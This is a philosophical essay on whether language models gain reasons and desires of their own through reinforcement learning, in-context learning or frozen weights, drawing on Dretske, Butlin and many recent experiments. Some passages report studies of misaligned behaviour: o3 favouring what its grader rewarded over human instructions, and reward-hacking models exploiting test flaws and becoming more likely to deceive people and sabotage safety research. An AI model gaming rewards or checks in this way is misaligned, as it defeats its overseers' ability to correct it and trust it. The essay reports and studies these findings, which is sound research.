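In the first stage of training, the model receives a passage of human writing and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the word the writer used and adjusts the weights to make that word more likely. Butlin notes that nobody has to label the data, but considers the process very similar to AlexNet's training because the feedback in both cases gives the correct output for each input.

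In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) describes reinforcement learning as the usual next step. The model writes its own answers, and a person or program scores them. Some questions, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder, have no right answer to check against. For these, developers rely on people's preferences, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training models from human feedback. For computer code, they can run tests. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, points out that user ratings, benchmark scores and passed tests are proxies for what people care about. Ward adds that reinforcement learning can help models that use tools, such as internet search, pursue goals over longer periods.

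### One step of each kind of learning

Suppose a model has to answer A or B. It gives the answers scores, a and b, which determine how likely it is to choose each one:

P(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Both scores start at 0, so each answer has a probability of 1/2. The model picks A at random and receives a reward of 1. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, called policy gradient, the training program then makes these changes:

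- score of the chosen answer: + step size × reward × (1 − its probability)
- score of the other answer: − step size × reward × its probability

With a step size of 1, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of A rises to about 73%. The same principle applies in a real network, except that the program adjusts the weights that produce the scores.

Now suppose the model doesn't choose anything, and the program supplies A as the correct answer. The standard supervised step raises A's score by 1 minus A's probability and lowers the other answer's score by that answer's probability. The scores again become 0.5 and −0.5.

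The two steps differ if the model picks B and gets a reward of 0. The policy-gradient step then changes nothing, and the model is still as likely to say B as A. The supervised step would have raised A to 73%, because it doesn't depend on which answer the model tries. A reward of −1 for B would have had the same effect as the supervised step, but only because A is the only other answer. With three equally likely answers, punishing B lowers its score by 2/3 and raises the scores of A and C by 1/3 each, so A and C remain equally likely until the model tries one of them. A supervised step would raise A's score by 2/3 and lower the other two by 1/3 each.

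So the two kinds of learning can change a network in exactly the same way. They differ in whose output the program tries out, and in whether a different output would have had a different result. The second difference also separated the rats that controlled their shocks from their yoked partners, which received the same shocks whatever their legs did. A supervised model isn't quite like a yoked rat, because its prediction affects the size of the change, though not which answer the program supplies. If it already gave A a probability of 99%, the step would raise A's score by only 0.01.

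### Whose consequences the model learns from

Butlin concluded in 2022 that language models trained only to predict text are not agents. He observes that the way people use these models obscures this, because each word a model produces joins the text from which it produces the next, so its choice of words has consequences. But the model can't have learned to exploit those consequences, because in training the next word came from a human writer whatever the model predicted. Some translation programs compare several complete sentences before choosing one, but Butlin doesn't count them as agents either, because they don't choose a sentence for its effect on what they will have to translate next.

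On Butlin's view, a language model could produce one output for the sake of later ones only if its outputs had affected its inputs during training and it had some way to evaluate sequences of outputs. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers seems to meet both conditions, since each word the model writes becomes part of its input and the score covers the whole answer. When a model learns to write code, run it, read the error message and try again, the message depends on the code. This makes it hard to object that the whole answer is a single action and the task therefore a bandit problem of the kind Butlin excludes. Much current training therefore probably produces agents by Butlin's standard, though training on prediction alone doesn't.

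Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, took a similar view of prediction in a 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*. He said that language models learn what a person did in some situation, whereas learning from experience means doing things and seeing what happens. When Patel suggested that predicting the next word was a goal, Sutton replied that it was "not a substantive goal", because predicting words doesn't influence which words come. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton has since co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience instead of from people.

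Patel answered that a model's wrong guess early in training is like a child's failed attempt at a word, so prediction is a sort of reinforcement learning with a very short horizon. The example of A and B supports his comparison, because the change in the network can be the same. But a child who says the wrong word may get the wrong toy, whereas a model's wrong guess about the next word of a recipe has no effect on the recipe.

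Sutton made an exception for mathematics, where he accepted that models can have the goal of finding a proof and "are in some way given that goal". He thought this was more like planning than like learning how the physical world responds. Whether the learning is the model's own depends less on this distinction than on whether the model's attempts at a proof affect how it changes, and in reinforcement learning they do.

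Human writing contains lessons from consequences, but they are the writers' lessons. Somebody who once threw water on a pan of burning oil may write that you should cover the pan with a lid. A model trained on that sentence learns to produce "lid" in the right place because the writer used the word there. The effect of lids on fires influenced the model only through the writer. Butlin says much the same about a network that learns to copy a skilled player's moves.

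People also learn a great deal by copying. Patel mentioned the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that hunting seals in the Arctic takes so many steps that nobody could work them all out, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton agreed, but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. A young hunter who learns by imitation surely still has her own reasons for making the bait as she does. But she has copied only a method, and she was hungry before anyone showed her how to hunt. A model that has only predicted text would have to get its desires from the text as well. So it is easier to see how copying could give a system its own beliefs than its own desires.

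Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, sets a stricter standard, on which a language model's strategy is externally supplied if it came from the prompt or from training. In the same way, if a person reads out a misleading script as instructed, the listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. Dretske holds nearly the opposite view, that the right sort of training makes a reason the agent's own. On Shkolnikov's standard, even the rat's lever pressing would have an external source. The standard serves Shkolnikov's purpose of stopping researchers from inferring that a model invented a deceptive aim whenever it produces a deceptive output. But it is too strict as an account of ownership, because it would exclude almost everything that animals and people learn from others.

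### Learning, selection or manufacture

Even if a model's own attempts determine how it changes, one might think that the engineers change it, through their program. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, distinguish the dispositions of objects, such as the fragility of glass, from abilities, which agents acquire through practice, by attempting something, getting feedback and adjusting. A chess program with fixed rules doesn't do this and will keep losing to any strategy that beats it, so Kasirzadeh and McGeer think its skill is more like fragility. They credit reinforcement learning systems with something closer to an agent's abilities, because these systems improve through trial and error.

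They also mention that people sometimes change an object's dispositions on purpose, as when a manufacturer tempers glass. A critic could say that gradient training is a kind of tempering. But reinforcement learning is more like practice in one respect, because the network's outputs determine which changes the program makes, while tempering doesn't depend on how the glass's earlier breakages turned out.

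Kasirzadeh and McGeer describe practice as intentional, and an untrained network can hardly intend to improve. The same is true of a rat that presses a lever for the first time by accident. If practice has to be intentional, it can't be what first makes a system an agent, so those who make learning the threshold should drop this requirement.

Suppose a company trains ten models and selects the most polite one for release. On Dretske's view of selection, which Neander disputes, the company's choice explains why its customers have a polite model, but not why that model is polite. Gradient descent changes the connections within one network, so by Dretske's test it is learning rather than selection.

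Butlin calls AlexNet's changes "endogenous", meaning that they come from within the system. This is accurate only if the system includes the training program, in which case developers remove part of the learner when training ends. If the system is just the network, something outside it makes all the changes.

Where the program runs probably matters less than it seems to. If a surgeon replaced the cells that produce a rat's reward signal with a radio receiver, and a computer in the next room sent exactly the signals those cells would have sent, the rat would still come to press the lever because pressing had brought food. It would be strange to say that the computer had learned to press the lever, or that nothing had.

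A better argument for calling training a form of manufacture is that the network had no appetite to begin with. An AI researcher who writes online as TurnTrout objects to comparing reward-trained models with people who work for money, because people already want money, whereas an AI doesn't start out wanting reward and is only updated by it. The experimenter had to rely on the rat's existing appetite, but an engineer who wants the model to answer B can reward B, and the same arithmetic will make B more likely. A network in training is therefore less independent of its trainers than the rat is of the experimenter.

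Rats don't choose their appetites, any more than a model chooses its reward function. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, argues that something must fix what counts as reward before reinforcement learning can start, "either by the designer or by 'biology'". The agent then learns by that standard and can't replace it. Sripada imagines an agent that gets more reward for cheese than for grapes. If it knows where its actions lead and makes no mistakes, it can't choose the grapes. A further standard for choosing between reward functions doesn't help, because something has to fix that standard too.

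Sripada concludes that no such agent is truly morally responsible for what it does, and that if people work this way, neither are we. Even support for a football team may depend on an inborn liking for companionship and displays of athletic skill. Sripada's argument is about responsibility, and a desire can be yours even if you aren't to blame for having it. But the argument does show that if we dismiss a model's desires just because something else determined what would reinforce it, we must also dismiss our own.

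Dog breeding is a problem for the reply that an engineered purpose is someone else's because an engineer, unlike evolution, has aims. Breeders wanted dogs that would fetch and chose which dogs to mate with that in mind, but few people would say that a retriever's love of fetching belongs to the breeders.

### The argument that models never see reward

A rat tastes its pellet, but it isn't clear that a network gets anything comparable. Butlin's 2026 slides, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, describe how training usually works. The network processes an input and produces an output, and then the program uses the reward to change the weights. This is too late for the reward to affect how the network processed that input. In the example of A and B, the reward of 1 appears in the program's formula but never in the network's input. The slides attribute the slogan "Models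 don't see reward" to Andy Han.

Butlin concludes that the reward doesn't give such a network a good or bad experience of the input. But the network could still learn from consequences. On Thorndike's theory, a rat learns from consequences without expecting any reward, and Dretske's account doesn't require such an expectation. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes a process of this kind, in which "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

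The argument is a bigger problem for Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, which requires representations to feed into a reward signal. If a separate program computes the reward from the finished answer, the signal is outside the network, and the network's representations affect it only by affecting the answer. A defender of the theory would have to count the training program as part of the system that desires, or look for something inside the network that works like a reward signal.

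In a method called algorithm distillation, by contrast, a network's input includes its past actions and the rewards that followed them, so a reward can affect what it does next. The Go program AlphaGo has a network that evaluates possible future positions, and these evaluations affect its choice of move even when no reward arrives. Butlin thinks this sort of evaluation is at least a candidate for what experiencing something as good or bad would require, leaving aside whether it is conscious.

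A system also doesn't have to receive reward to aim at it. People can work for fame after their death, which they will never experience. The same essay argues that agents trained by reinforcement learning won't come to value reward primarily for its own sake, but a more recent experiment suggests that some models take account of how they will be graded. As Rogero reports, Højmark and colleagues, in a 2026 collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, trained OpenAI's model o3 on assumptions about what users and developers preferred and what the grading program rewarded. They then tested what o3 did when human instructions conflicted with what the grader rewarded. It strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on. This leaves open whether o3 sought high grades for their own sake or treated them as a guide to doing the task well.

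### Whether a copy inherits the history

Developers can copy a trained model's weights onto many computers. Ward asks whether each copy of a model that qualified as a person would be a separate individual, and what would follow if one copy then had a little more training. Ward thinks it is unclear whether these questions have definite answers.

A copy of a model differs from Swampman, who resembles Davidson by accident. If the original model came to favour A because A had earned a reward, that reward also helps explain why the copy favours A. But Dretske wanted the explanation to come from the results of the individual's own behaviour. If every running copy is a new individual, it is related to the original as the robot Cog-II was to Cog, and it starts out with no reasons of its own.

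That would exclude almost every model in use, however good its training was. Suppose a company has only one copy of a model and moves it to a new computer over the weekend. It seems absurd that the model could have reasons on Friday and none on Monday. A person who wakes up after an operation doesn't have to earn their reasons again, because their brain is still organised as their past left it. We should probably say the same about the copy. If the company instead loads the model onto two computers, two individuals will share a single past, which is odd but not contradictory.

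Kasirzadeh and McGeer accept that a physical duplicate of a skilled creature would have the same abilities without having practised. They add that the example can mislead us about living things, whose abilities fade without use. A pianist's duplicate would soon have to practise to keep playing well, but a stored file doesn't degrade from disuse.

Butlin says his claims are about particular implementations of algorithms, not the algorithms themselves. This suggests that the possible agent is the running copy of a model. But he also holds that an output is an action if it results from the right sort of learning, and a copy's outputs do result from such learning, through the file of trained weights.

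The harder problem for any theory based on history is that different histories can produce the same weights. Suppose one network tries A and is rewarded, while an otherwise identical network is given A as the correct answer. After one training step, their weights are the same. Examining the weights could not show which network had learned from the consequences of its own choice.

Something similar has happened in practice. Rogero recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several of its models began to mention goblins so often. The company had tried to give a model a nerdy personality, and its scoring system happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the model learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of its answers to train other models. By Butlin's standard, the first model may have mentioned goblins because doing so had earned reward, while a model that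 only copied those answers was imitating. A difference in history alone could matter, as it does with counterfeit banknotes, but it is less obvious why it should when the remarks about goblins are identical.

### What training recruits

If training is learning, it can still be unclear what the model has learned to want. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and only the coin brought a reward. When the experimenters later put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

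Later work found the same. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and carried on past it, so even this small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

On Dretske's account, an internal state's content depends on which condition explains why the state gained control of behaviour. The rat's training determined which condition this was, because the lamp and the tone often occurred separately. In CoinRun, the coin, the wall and the end of the level always appeared together. A state that indicated the way to one of them indicated the way to them all, so the history of rewards doesn't determine which of them explains the state's control.

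Dretske could point out that the coin produced the reward. By his definition of a pure desire, the agent then wants coins, although it runs straight past them. He could say instead that the network had a state that indicated the rightward direction, and no state that indicated coins as such. That may well be true, but we would have to examine the network or test it in new levels to find out. Langosco and colleagues did further such tests, and found that the agent was trying to move right rather than to reach a wall. We learn more about the agent's goal from what it did in situations it had never learned about than from its training.

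The agents also had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that predicted future reward during training. The actor learned to go in a certain direction, while the critic came to associate reward with a certain place. Someone who holds a dispositional theory would look for the agent's desire in the actor. Someone who ties desire to reward would presumably look in the critic, and might find a different desire there.

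Putting the coin in a random place in only 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that when the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. These levels separated the possible goals for the agent, as hearing the tone without the lamp did for the rat.

The learner's own tendencies also affect what it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had rewarded colour and shape equally, so something about the network must have made colour easier to learn.

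In another game, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless. The agent's interest in keys outlasted their usefulness, so it is more like a habit, or a desire for keys in their own right, than like the traveller's derived desire for a bus ticket.

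Language models have already learned far more when reinforcement learning begins. A 2026 conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, describes training several models in a maze designed to have no emotional associations. The researchers compared the models' internal activity on rewarded and punished paths. When they added the pattern linked to punishment during unrelated tasks, the models described themselves more negatively, refused more, expressed more uncertainty and kept abandoning lines of reasoning. The pattern linked to reward had the opposite effects.

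These patterns already had such effects in models that had never been in the maze. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning recruited an existing representation of how well things were going for the system's goals. Dretske used "recruitment" in a similar way, since he thought that learning puts an existing indicator to use. But most of the effects remained when the researchers used supervised training instead, so those effects don't depend on the model trying things for itself. Butlin also suggests that the evaluative states researchers have found in language models come more from modelling personas than from reinforcement learning. If so, reward may give these states new functions, but it isn't what first lets them influence behaviour.

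What a model learns from a reward also depends on how it interprets the task. Rogero describes Anthropic's finding that when models learned to get high scores by exploiting flaws in their tests, they also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the models during training that such exploits were acceptable reduced this effect. A model could then produce the same exploit and earn the same reward, yet learn something different. On Dretske's account, a natural explanation is that the instruction changed which internal states were active when the reward came. Training might then strengthen a state that indicates what the user allows instead of one that indicates a chance to cheat. This is a guess, since researchers still don't understand well why the technique works.

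## Whether a model with frozen weights can still have reasons and desires

Even if reinforcement learning counts as a model's own learning, developers often stop it before they release the model. Anyone who ties reasons and desires to learning has to decide whether the model keeps any it gained in training. They could count a state as the model's own reason if past learning from consequences explains why that state now controls behaviour. Or they could require that the model still be able to learn from what it does.

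### Past history or present ability

Butlin saw some attraction in requiring that a system can still learn, but in 2022 he argued that past learning is enough. On his view, an output is an action if it results from a learning process that is sensitive to later effects, and an agent is whatever performs actions. Suppose a network learns a video game where it must hit a ball with a paddle, and engineers then freeze its weights. It moves the paddle left because such moves led to higher scores in training. This explanation is just as good after training ends, so the move is still an action.

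Butlin thinks this approach has two advantages. One is that a system's history can set a standard of success for it, as a heart's history does. The network is supposed to score points because its training promoted scoring points. The ability to learn wouldn't set such a standard by itself, since a new network that could learn any game isn't yet supposed to win one. The other advantage is that the approach helps identify which of an agent's outputs are actions. We need an account of this even for agents that can learn, since a person who can learn also sneezes, and a sneeze isn't an action.

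These arguments show that the ability to learn isn't enough for reasons and desires, but one could still require it in addition to the right history. Suppose someone reverses the controls after the network has stopped learning, so that its command to go left now moves the paddle right. The network will steer away from the ball for as long as the game runs. A rat in the same position would probably soon do something else. This might suggest that the network never wanted to hit the ball and only has a very rigid habit.

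In 2023, Zachary Kenton and colleagues defined agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The frozen network fails this test by itself. But the network together with its training process passes, because the network would have learned the opposite moves if someone had reversed the controls before training. The definition therefore excludes frozen networks only if the training process isn't part of the system.

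In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) argue that a system solves problems by its own abilities, rather than by chance or outside manipulation, partly because it keeps adjusting when its actions don't turn out as expected. This is probably the best reason to require that a system still be able to learn. However, they treat learning as one of seven capacities that come in degrees, and they call even a sponge larva an agent of a very limited kind. On their view, a frozen model could still be an agent, though to a lesser degree.

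On Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory, a man whose brain has temporarily stopped changing can keep his desires, because he still has reward signals. A released language model may have no such signals, because the program that computed its rewards in training is no longer running. If that program was the only source of reward signals, the model lost any desires it had on the day of its release, even though it still answered questions in the same way. Someone who holds the theory must either accept this or find a reward signal inside the model.

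### A person who can no longer form memories

Suppose an illness has left a woman named Ruth unable to form new memories, though she still remembers her life before it. Every morning she wants coffee and hopes that her daughter will visit. Real people with amnesia can often still learn new skills, but Ruth can't, so nothing that happens to her today will change what she does tomorrow.

Hardly anyone would say that Ruth has stopped wanting her daughter to visit. Butlin's approach can explain this, since much of what Ruth does still results from a lifetime of learning. Those who think desire requires an ability to make lasting changes seem to get her case wrong.

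They could reply that Ruth still learns for a few minutes at a time. If the front door sticks, she tries the back door, though she will have forgotten about it by lunch. Perhaps this short-lived learning is enough. But suppose she loses it too, and keeps pulling at the front door, retaining no trace of having failed. She would still seem to want to go out, since she would thank anyone who opened the door and then walk through it. Her brain may also still produce reward signals, in which case Arpaly and Schroeder can agree that she wants to go out.

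Ruth's case counts against requiring a live ability to learn, but it doesn't show that her history matters. Even if Ludwig's five-minute-old agent shared Ruth's inability to form memories, it would seem to want water when thirsty as much as she does. If so, wanting something requires neither past nor present learning, and depends instead on how the person is organised now. Being frozen then wouldn't prevent a language model from wanting things. But it doesn't follow that a frozen model does want things, because a language model lacks much of a person's organisation, including anything like thirst.

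### Learning from text instead of changing weights

A frozen model may still be able to learn in context. If a program adds a score to the model's input after each attempt, the next attempt can depend on how the earlier ones turned out. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

Laskin and colleagues introduced algorithm distillation in 2022. They recorded reinforcement learning systems learning tasks, from clumsy first attempts to skilled last ones, and then trained a second network to predict each action from the actions and rewards before it. This training was supervised, but to predict a learner's actions, the network had to choose better actions as the record grew longer. The network then improved at new tasks with its weights frozen. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, point out that it improved even when the best choices were the opposite of those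 in training, so it can't simply have memorised which choices were good.

Algorithm distillation is an odd case for Butlin because the second network acquired its weights by imitation, which on his view wouldn't make it an agent. But his definition requires only that a process of the right kind explain the outputs, and learning within the context may be such a process. The network might then become an agent partway through a task, even though its own actions had never changed its weights.

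Song and colleagues tested whether ordinary language models can learn in a similar way without special training. One task was the Game of 24, in which the model must make 24 from four numbers using simple arithmetic. For example, 4, 7, 8 and 8 give (7 − 8/8) × 4. GPT-4.1 made 50 attempts at each of 100 problems, with access to its earlier attempts and their scores. It solved 90% of the problems at some point, compared with 49% when it made separate attempts and the experimenters picked the best one. Its performance fell when they set all the scores to zero.

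GPT-4.1 itself produced the scores in this game by rating, after each step, how likely the remaining numbers were to make 24. These scores are consequences only in a weak sense, since the model was responding to its own ratings. In ScienceWorld, a text-based game about school science experiments, the rewards came from the game, and GPT-4.1 mini did about 20% better with this method than with the alternatives, such as writing a reflection on each failed attempt.

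*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) used a simpler task. A model chose between two planets 250 times, winning or losing 100 coins each time. At some stages one planet paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, but the odds changed without warning. Before each choice, the model received a list of its earlier choices and their results. The experimenters ran each of three models 200 times under each of two schedules.

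All three models chose the same planet again after more than 93% of wins, but they reacted much less to losses. People in a similar task switched after about half of their losses, whereas Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 switched after 21–24% and DeepSeek-V3.2 after less than 4%. When the better planet changed, people kept choosing the old one for about three turns, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 for seven to eleven, and DeepSeek for twenty or more. Even so, when the order of the changes was random, Gemini-3 won 136 times on average, about as often as people did.

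### Learning from rewards or copying examples

A model that improves after seeing scores may not have improved because of them. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen-3.5-9B its earlier attempts under several conditions. In one they reversed the scores, so the worst attempts appeared best. In others they made the scores random or left them out. The model improved almost as much in all these conditions as it did with the true scores.

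They then gave six models a fixed set of five earlier attempts at each of several programming problems, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs. In 213 pairs, seeing the attempts with their true scores didn't help. In 133, it helped, but random or reversed scores worked at least as well. True scores helped more than both random and reversed scores in the remaining 14.

The random scores serve as a control, like the shocks given to yoked rats. The model improved about as much with random scores as with real ones, so most of its improvement wasn't learning from consequences. Having examples to copy seems to have mattered more, and the model copied bad ones too. It repeated its worst attempt 2.5% of the time when it could see that attempt and its low score, compared with 0.7% when it saw no attempts. True scores shifted the model only slightly towards good attempts and away from bad ones. Moving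 the best attempt to the end of the list had a much larger effect, raising the rate at which the model repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%.

These results differ partly because a list of planets contains nothing useful except which choices won, whereas an attempt at a program contains plenty of useful code whether or not it works. Kwon and colleagues also didn't test any very large models, which may make more use of scores. A plausible conclusion is that language models can learn from rewards in their context but often improve without doing so. Tests of whether an agent learns from consequences should therefore include a trial with random rewards.

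### Looking for reward signals inside models

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for the signal that drives such learning. They had Llama 3 70B, which was trained only to predict text, play a game with two choices per round. The first choice earned no reward but determined which rewards were available for the second. Q-learning, which uses later rewards to update the value of earlier actions, fitted the model's choices better than a rule based only on immediate rewards. The researchers also found a feature in the model that roughly tracked the prediction error Q-learning would compute (a correlation of 0.58). When they switched this feature off, the model played worse.

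*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports that, while a model was solving a problem, fewer than 1% of the units in a layer were enough to predict whether it would get the right answer. Another small group tracked whether each step had made success more or less likely. Turning off the top 1% of the first group in one layer cut a model's score on a mathematics test from 75.2% to 37.0%, while turning off random units made almost no difference. The model's ability to recall facts hardly suffered. Xu and colleagues call these interventions preliminary evidence, partly because the units they chose may matter for other reasons, such as being unusually active.

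Llama's signal is the better candidate for what the reward theory requires, because it seems to help the model learn from rewards during the game. The signals that Xu and colleagues found might only help a model judge how well a solution is going.

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, distinguishes between representations of value that guide a current choice and those that update what the system has stored for future choices. Williams found no evidence that the reward-related pattern in models trained on mazes produced such updates. Learning within the context is therefore the more promising place to look for a frozen model's reward signal.

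### Whether a temporary change is recruitment

An indicator that gains control of a model's choices only while certain text remains in the input may not have been recruited in Dretske's sense. Before each choice of planet, the experimenters' program sent the model the whole list of earlier results, so the list looks like part of the triggering cause and the weights look like the structuring cause. If someone typed in a false list, the model would respond the same way, even though it had never made those choices.

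But one could also regard the request for the next choice as the trigger, and the earlier results as what made the model answer it with one planet rather than the other. Dretske's distinction depends on which effect one is explaining, so he could accept this. The possibility of a false list doesn't matter much either. A surgeon could in principle wire a rat to press a lever, but other rats would still have learned to press it.

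It also should not matter that the change disappears with the text, since a rat that forgets its training after an hour has still learned something for that hour. It matters more whether the consequences caused the change, and in Kwon and colleagues' experiments they mostly did not. Where they did, as seems to have happened with the planets, we could reasonably speak of temporary recruitment. Even then, the model's general ability to use such results came from its training.

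Learning in context goes some way towards meeting the conditions for unlimited associative learning, though not always in the way an animal would:

- **New combinations.** Models can produce new programs and long series of actions in response to rewards. But Kwon and colleagues found that scrambling the order of the actions in earlier attempts did little harm, so the models may not have learned the series as a unit.
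- **Gaps in time.** Llama learned to make a first choice that paid off only after the second. This is easier for a model than for a rabbit, because the earlier events are still there in the text and the model doesn't have to keep a trace of them.
- **Second-order learning.** In Llama's game, the first choice became valuable because it led to a situation that was already valuable. This comes close, but the full sequence also ended in reward, so it isn't a clean test of whether a model can learn from a signal that has never come with the reward itself.
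- **Changing values.** Models do change their choices when the better planet changes, though more slowly than people. They see the new results as they go, so this shows relearning, not the strict kind of revaluing that goal-directed behaviour requires.

### Saved memory and continual training

Systems in use in late 2026 can make such changes last longer by saving text. Kwon and colleagues describe agents that act, receive feedback, store the results in memory, and read them before the next attempt. They report that agents increasingly improve this way rather than by changing their weights. If an agent deletes the wrong file on Monday, saves a note about it, and checks more carefully on Friday because of the note, a consequence of its behaviour has lastingly changed what it does.

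When Kwon and colleagues replaced the earlier attempts in the model's memory with written lessons, the model stopped copying those attempts, even though the lessons still described what had failed. But a model that follows a written lesson is doing what it would do if a person had written the same advice, so the learning from consequences takes place in the whole cycle of acting, writing and reading, not in the model alone.

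Developers don't usually update a released language model's weights continually in response to its own use yet, though Sutton's new company hopes to do so. A developer could also train the next version of a model on records of the current version's conversations. The consequences of the first model's behaviour would then shape its successor, which is more like a parent's experience affecting its children than a rat learning from a food pellet. Even continual updating wouldn't be enough for Butlin if the updates only taught the model to copy corrected answers.

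### What changes when an outcome loses its value

If a frozen model can want things, it should pass something like the outcome devaluation test for rats. Passing wouldn't prove that the model searches ahead. *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that a system could also pass by storing predictions of which situations usually follow its actions.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, come closest to such a test. They had two models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, and found a pattern of internal activity that predicted which tasks each model preferred. They then added instructions such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt. The models' choices shifted accordingly, without any reward or relearning, and the internal pattern predicted the shifts very well (a correlation of about 0.95).

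When the researchers strengthened the pattern for one task and weakened it for the other, Gemma-3-27B chose the first task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when they did the reverse. Williams adds that similar interventions had no effect in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, and that removing the pattern from Gemma hardly affected its ordinary choices. The pattern is therefore at most part of how Gemma chooses.

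This is good evidence that a frozen model can represent how much it favours something and act accordingly. But the models were choosing tasks, not using a learned action to bring about an outcome, so the experiment tests for something like a desire but not for the accompanying belief that an action will achieve it. The instruction may also have led the model to play someone who loves cheese. When the researchers asked for an evil character instead, the same internal pattern represented a preference for harmful tasks over harmless ones. If these are desires, they may belong to a character that the model can stop playing as soon as the prompt changes.

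*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Seven models wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. For each task, a model received two prompts that differed only in what would happen if it succeeded, such as saving a certain number of people from one country or another. Judges who hadn't seen these promises compared the results. The models didn't reliably produce better work for the outcomes they preferred. A preference that affects what a model chooses when asked, but not how hard it works, isn't a very convincing desire. However, the models may already have been writing as well as they could, or may not have believed that an essay would save anyone.

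People also stick with goals too long, so a model's failure to change course isn't always evidence that it lacks desires. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes an experiment in which people kept pursuing a goal long after it had stopped being the best one. Language models did the same to varying degrees. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals, it was less likely than people to pick the best alternative.

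### Evaluation without continuing rewards

In his 2026 slides, Butlin argues that a system doesn't need ongoing reinforcement learning in order to evaluate things. He proposes that an experience is pleasant or unpleasant because it picks out something, such as a present action or an imagined situation, and motivates a response that treats it as good or bad. The response may be to learn to do the same thing again, but it may also be to carry on, stop, approach or move away immediately, all of which a system with frozen weights could do.

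Past conditioning might make you turn left at a junction without your evaluating the junction or the turn. The frozen network that keeps steering its paddle away from the ball may have only a large collection of such conditioned responses. AlphaGo, however, still evaluates possible positions after its training has ended. If a desire must involve evaluating an outcome, there is a stronger case that AlphaGo has desires than that the paddle network does, although neither is still learning.

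Butlin's argument is about pleasant and unpleasant states, not desires, and he says a complete theory would need more detail about what such states must do. But his argument fits what Ruth's case suggests. Learning may explain how a system came to evaluate things as it does, but the system can keep using those evaluations after learning stops.

### Where the system ends

Whether a frozen model still learns also depends on what one counts as the model. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that a system is an agent only relative to a set of choices, which they call a frame. The choices are where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. For example, a system with a fixed rule adapts if responding differently to different inputs is enough, but not if its response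 to the same input has to change. Abel and colleagues note that Kenton and colleagues also accept that their own method finds agents only relative to a frame.

A model with frozen weights may learn a good deal from a conversation if we count the growing text or a file of saved notes as part of the system, but the weights alone learn nothing. Abel and colleagues call such choices about what to include arbitrary, but they seem less arbitrary once we know why we are asking. To find out whether the results of a system's behaviour affect what it does later, we have to include the place where it stores those results, just as we include the parts of a rat's brain that store its memories. This doesn't settle whose purposes the system serves, especially if its owner can rewrite the file at any time.

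The table shows what the main theories imply about four kinds of language model, assuming that reinforcement learning counts as a model's own learning and that the last model's weights change because of the consequences of its own outputs.

| Theory | Trained only to predict text | Trained by reinforcement learning, then frozen | Frozen but learning in context | Still updating its weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
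| Dretske | Probably has reasons, since training recruits internal states, as in AlexNet | Keeps the reasons it gained in training | May gain temporary reasons if real consequences change its behaviour | Can gain lasting new reasons |
| Butlin (2022) | Not an agent | Still an agent | An agent if training made it one; otherwise perhaps one while it learns from later effects | An agent if the updates are sensitive to later effects |
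| Arpaly and Schroeder | No desires without an internal reward signal | No desires once reward signals stop, unless the model produces its own | Possibly has desires, if an internal reward signal guides the learning | Has desires if its representations of outcomes feed into the reward signal |
| Ginsburg and Jablonka | No evidence of felt needs | No evidence of felt needs | Meets some conditions for unlimited associative learning, but this wouldn't show felt needs in a machine | Could meet more of the conditions, with the same limitation |
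| Dispositional theories | Probably few stable desires, since it continues almost any text | Has desires if it flexibly pursues the same outcomes across many situations | The same test applies, and learning may make it more flexible | The same test applies, and updating isn't required |
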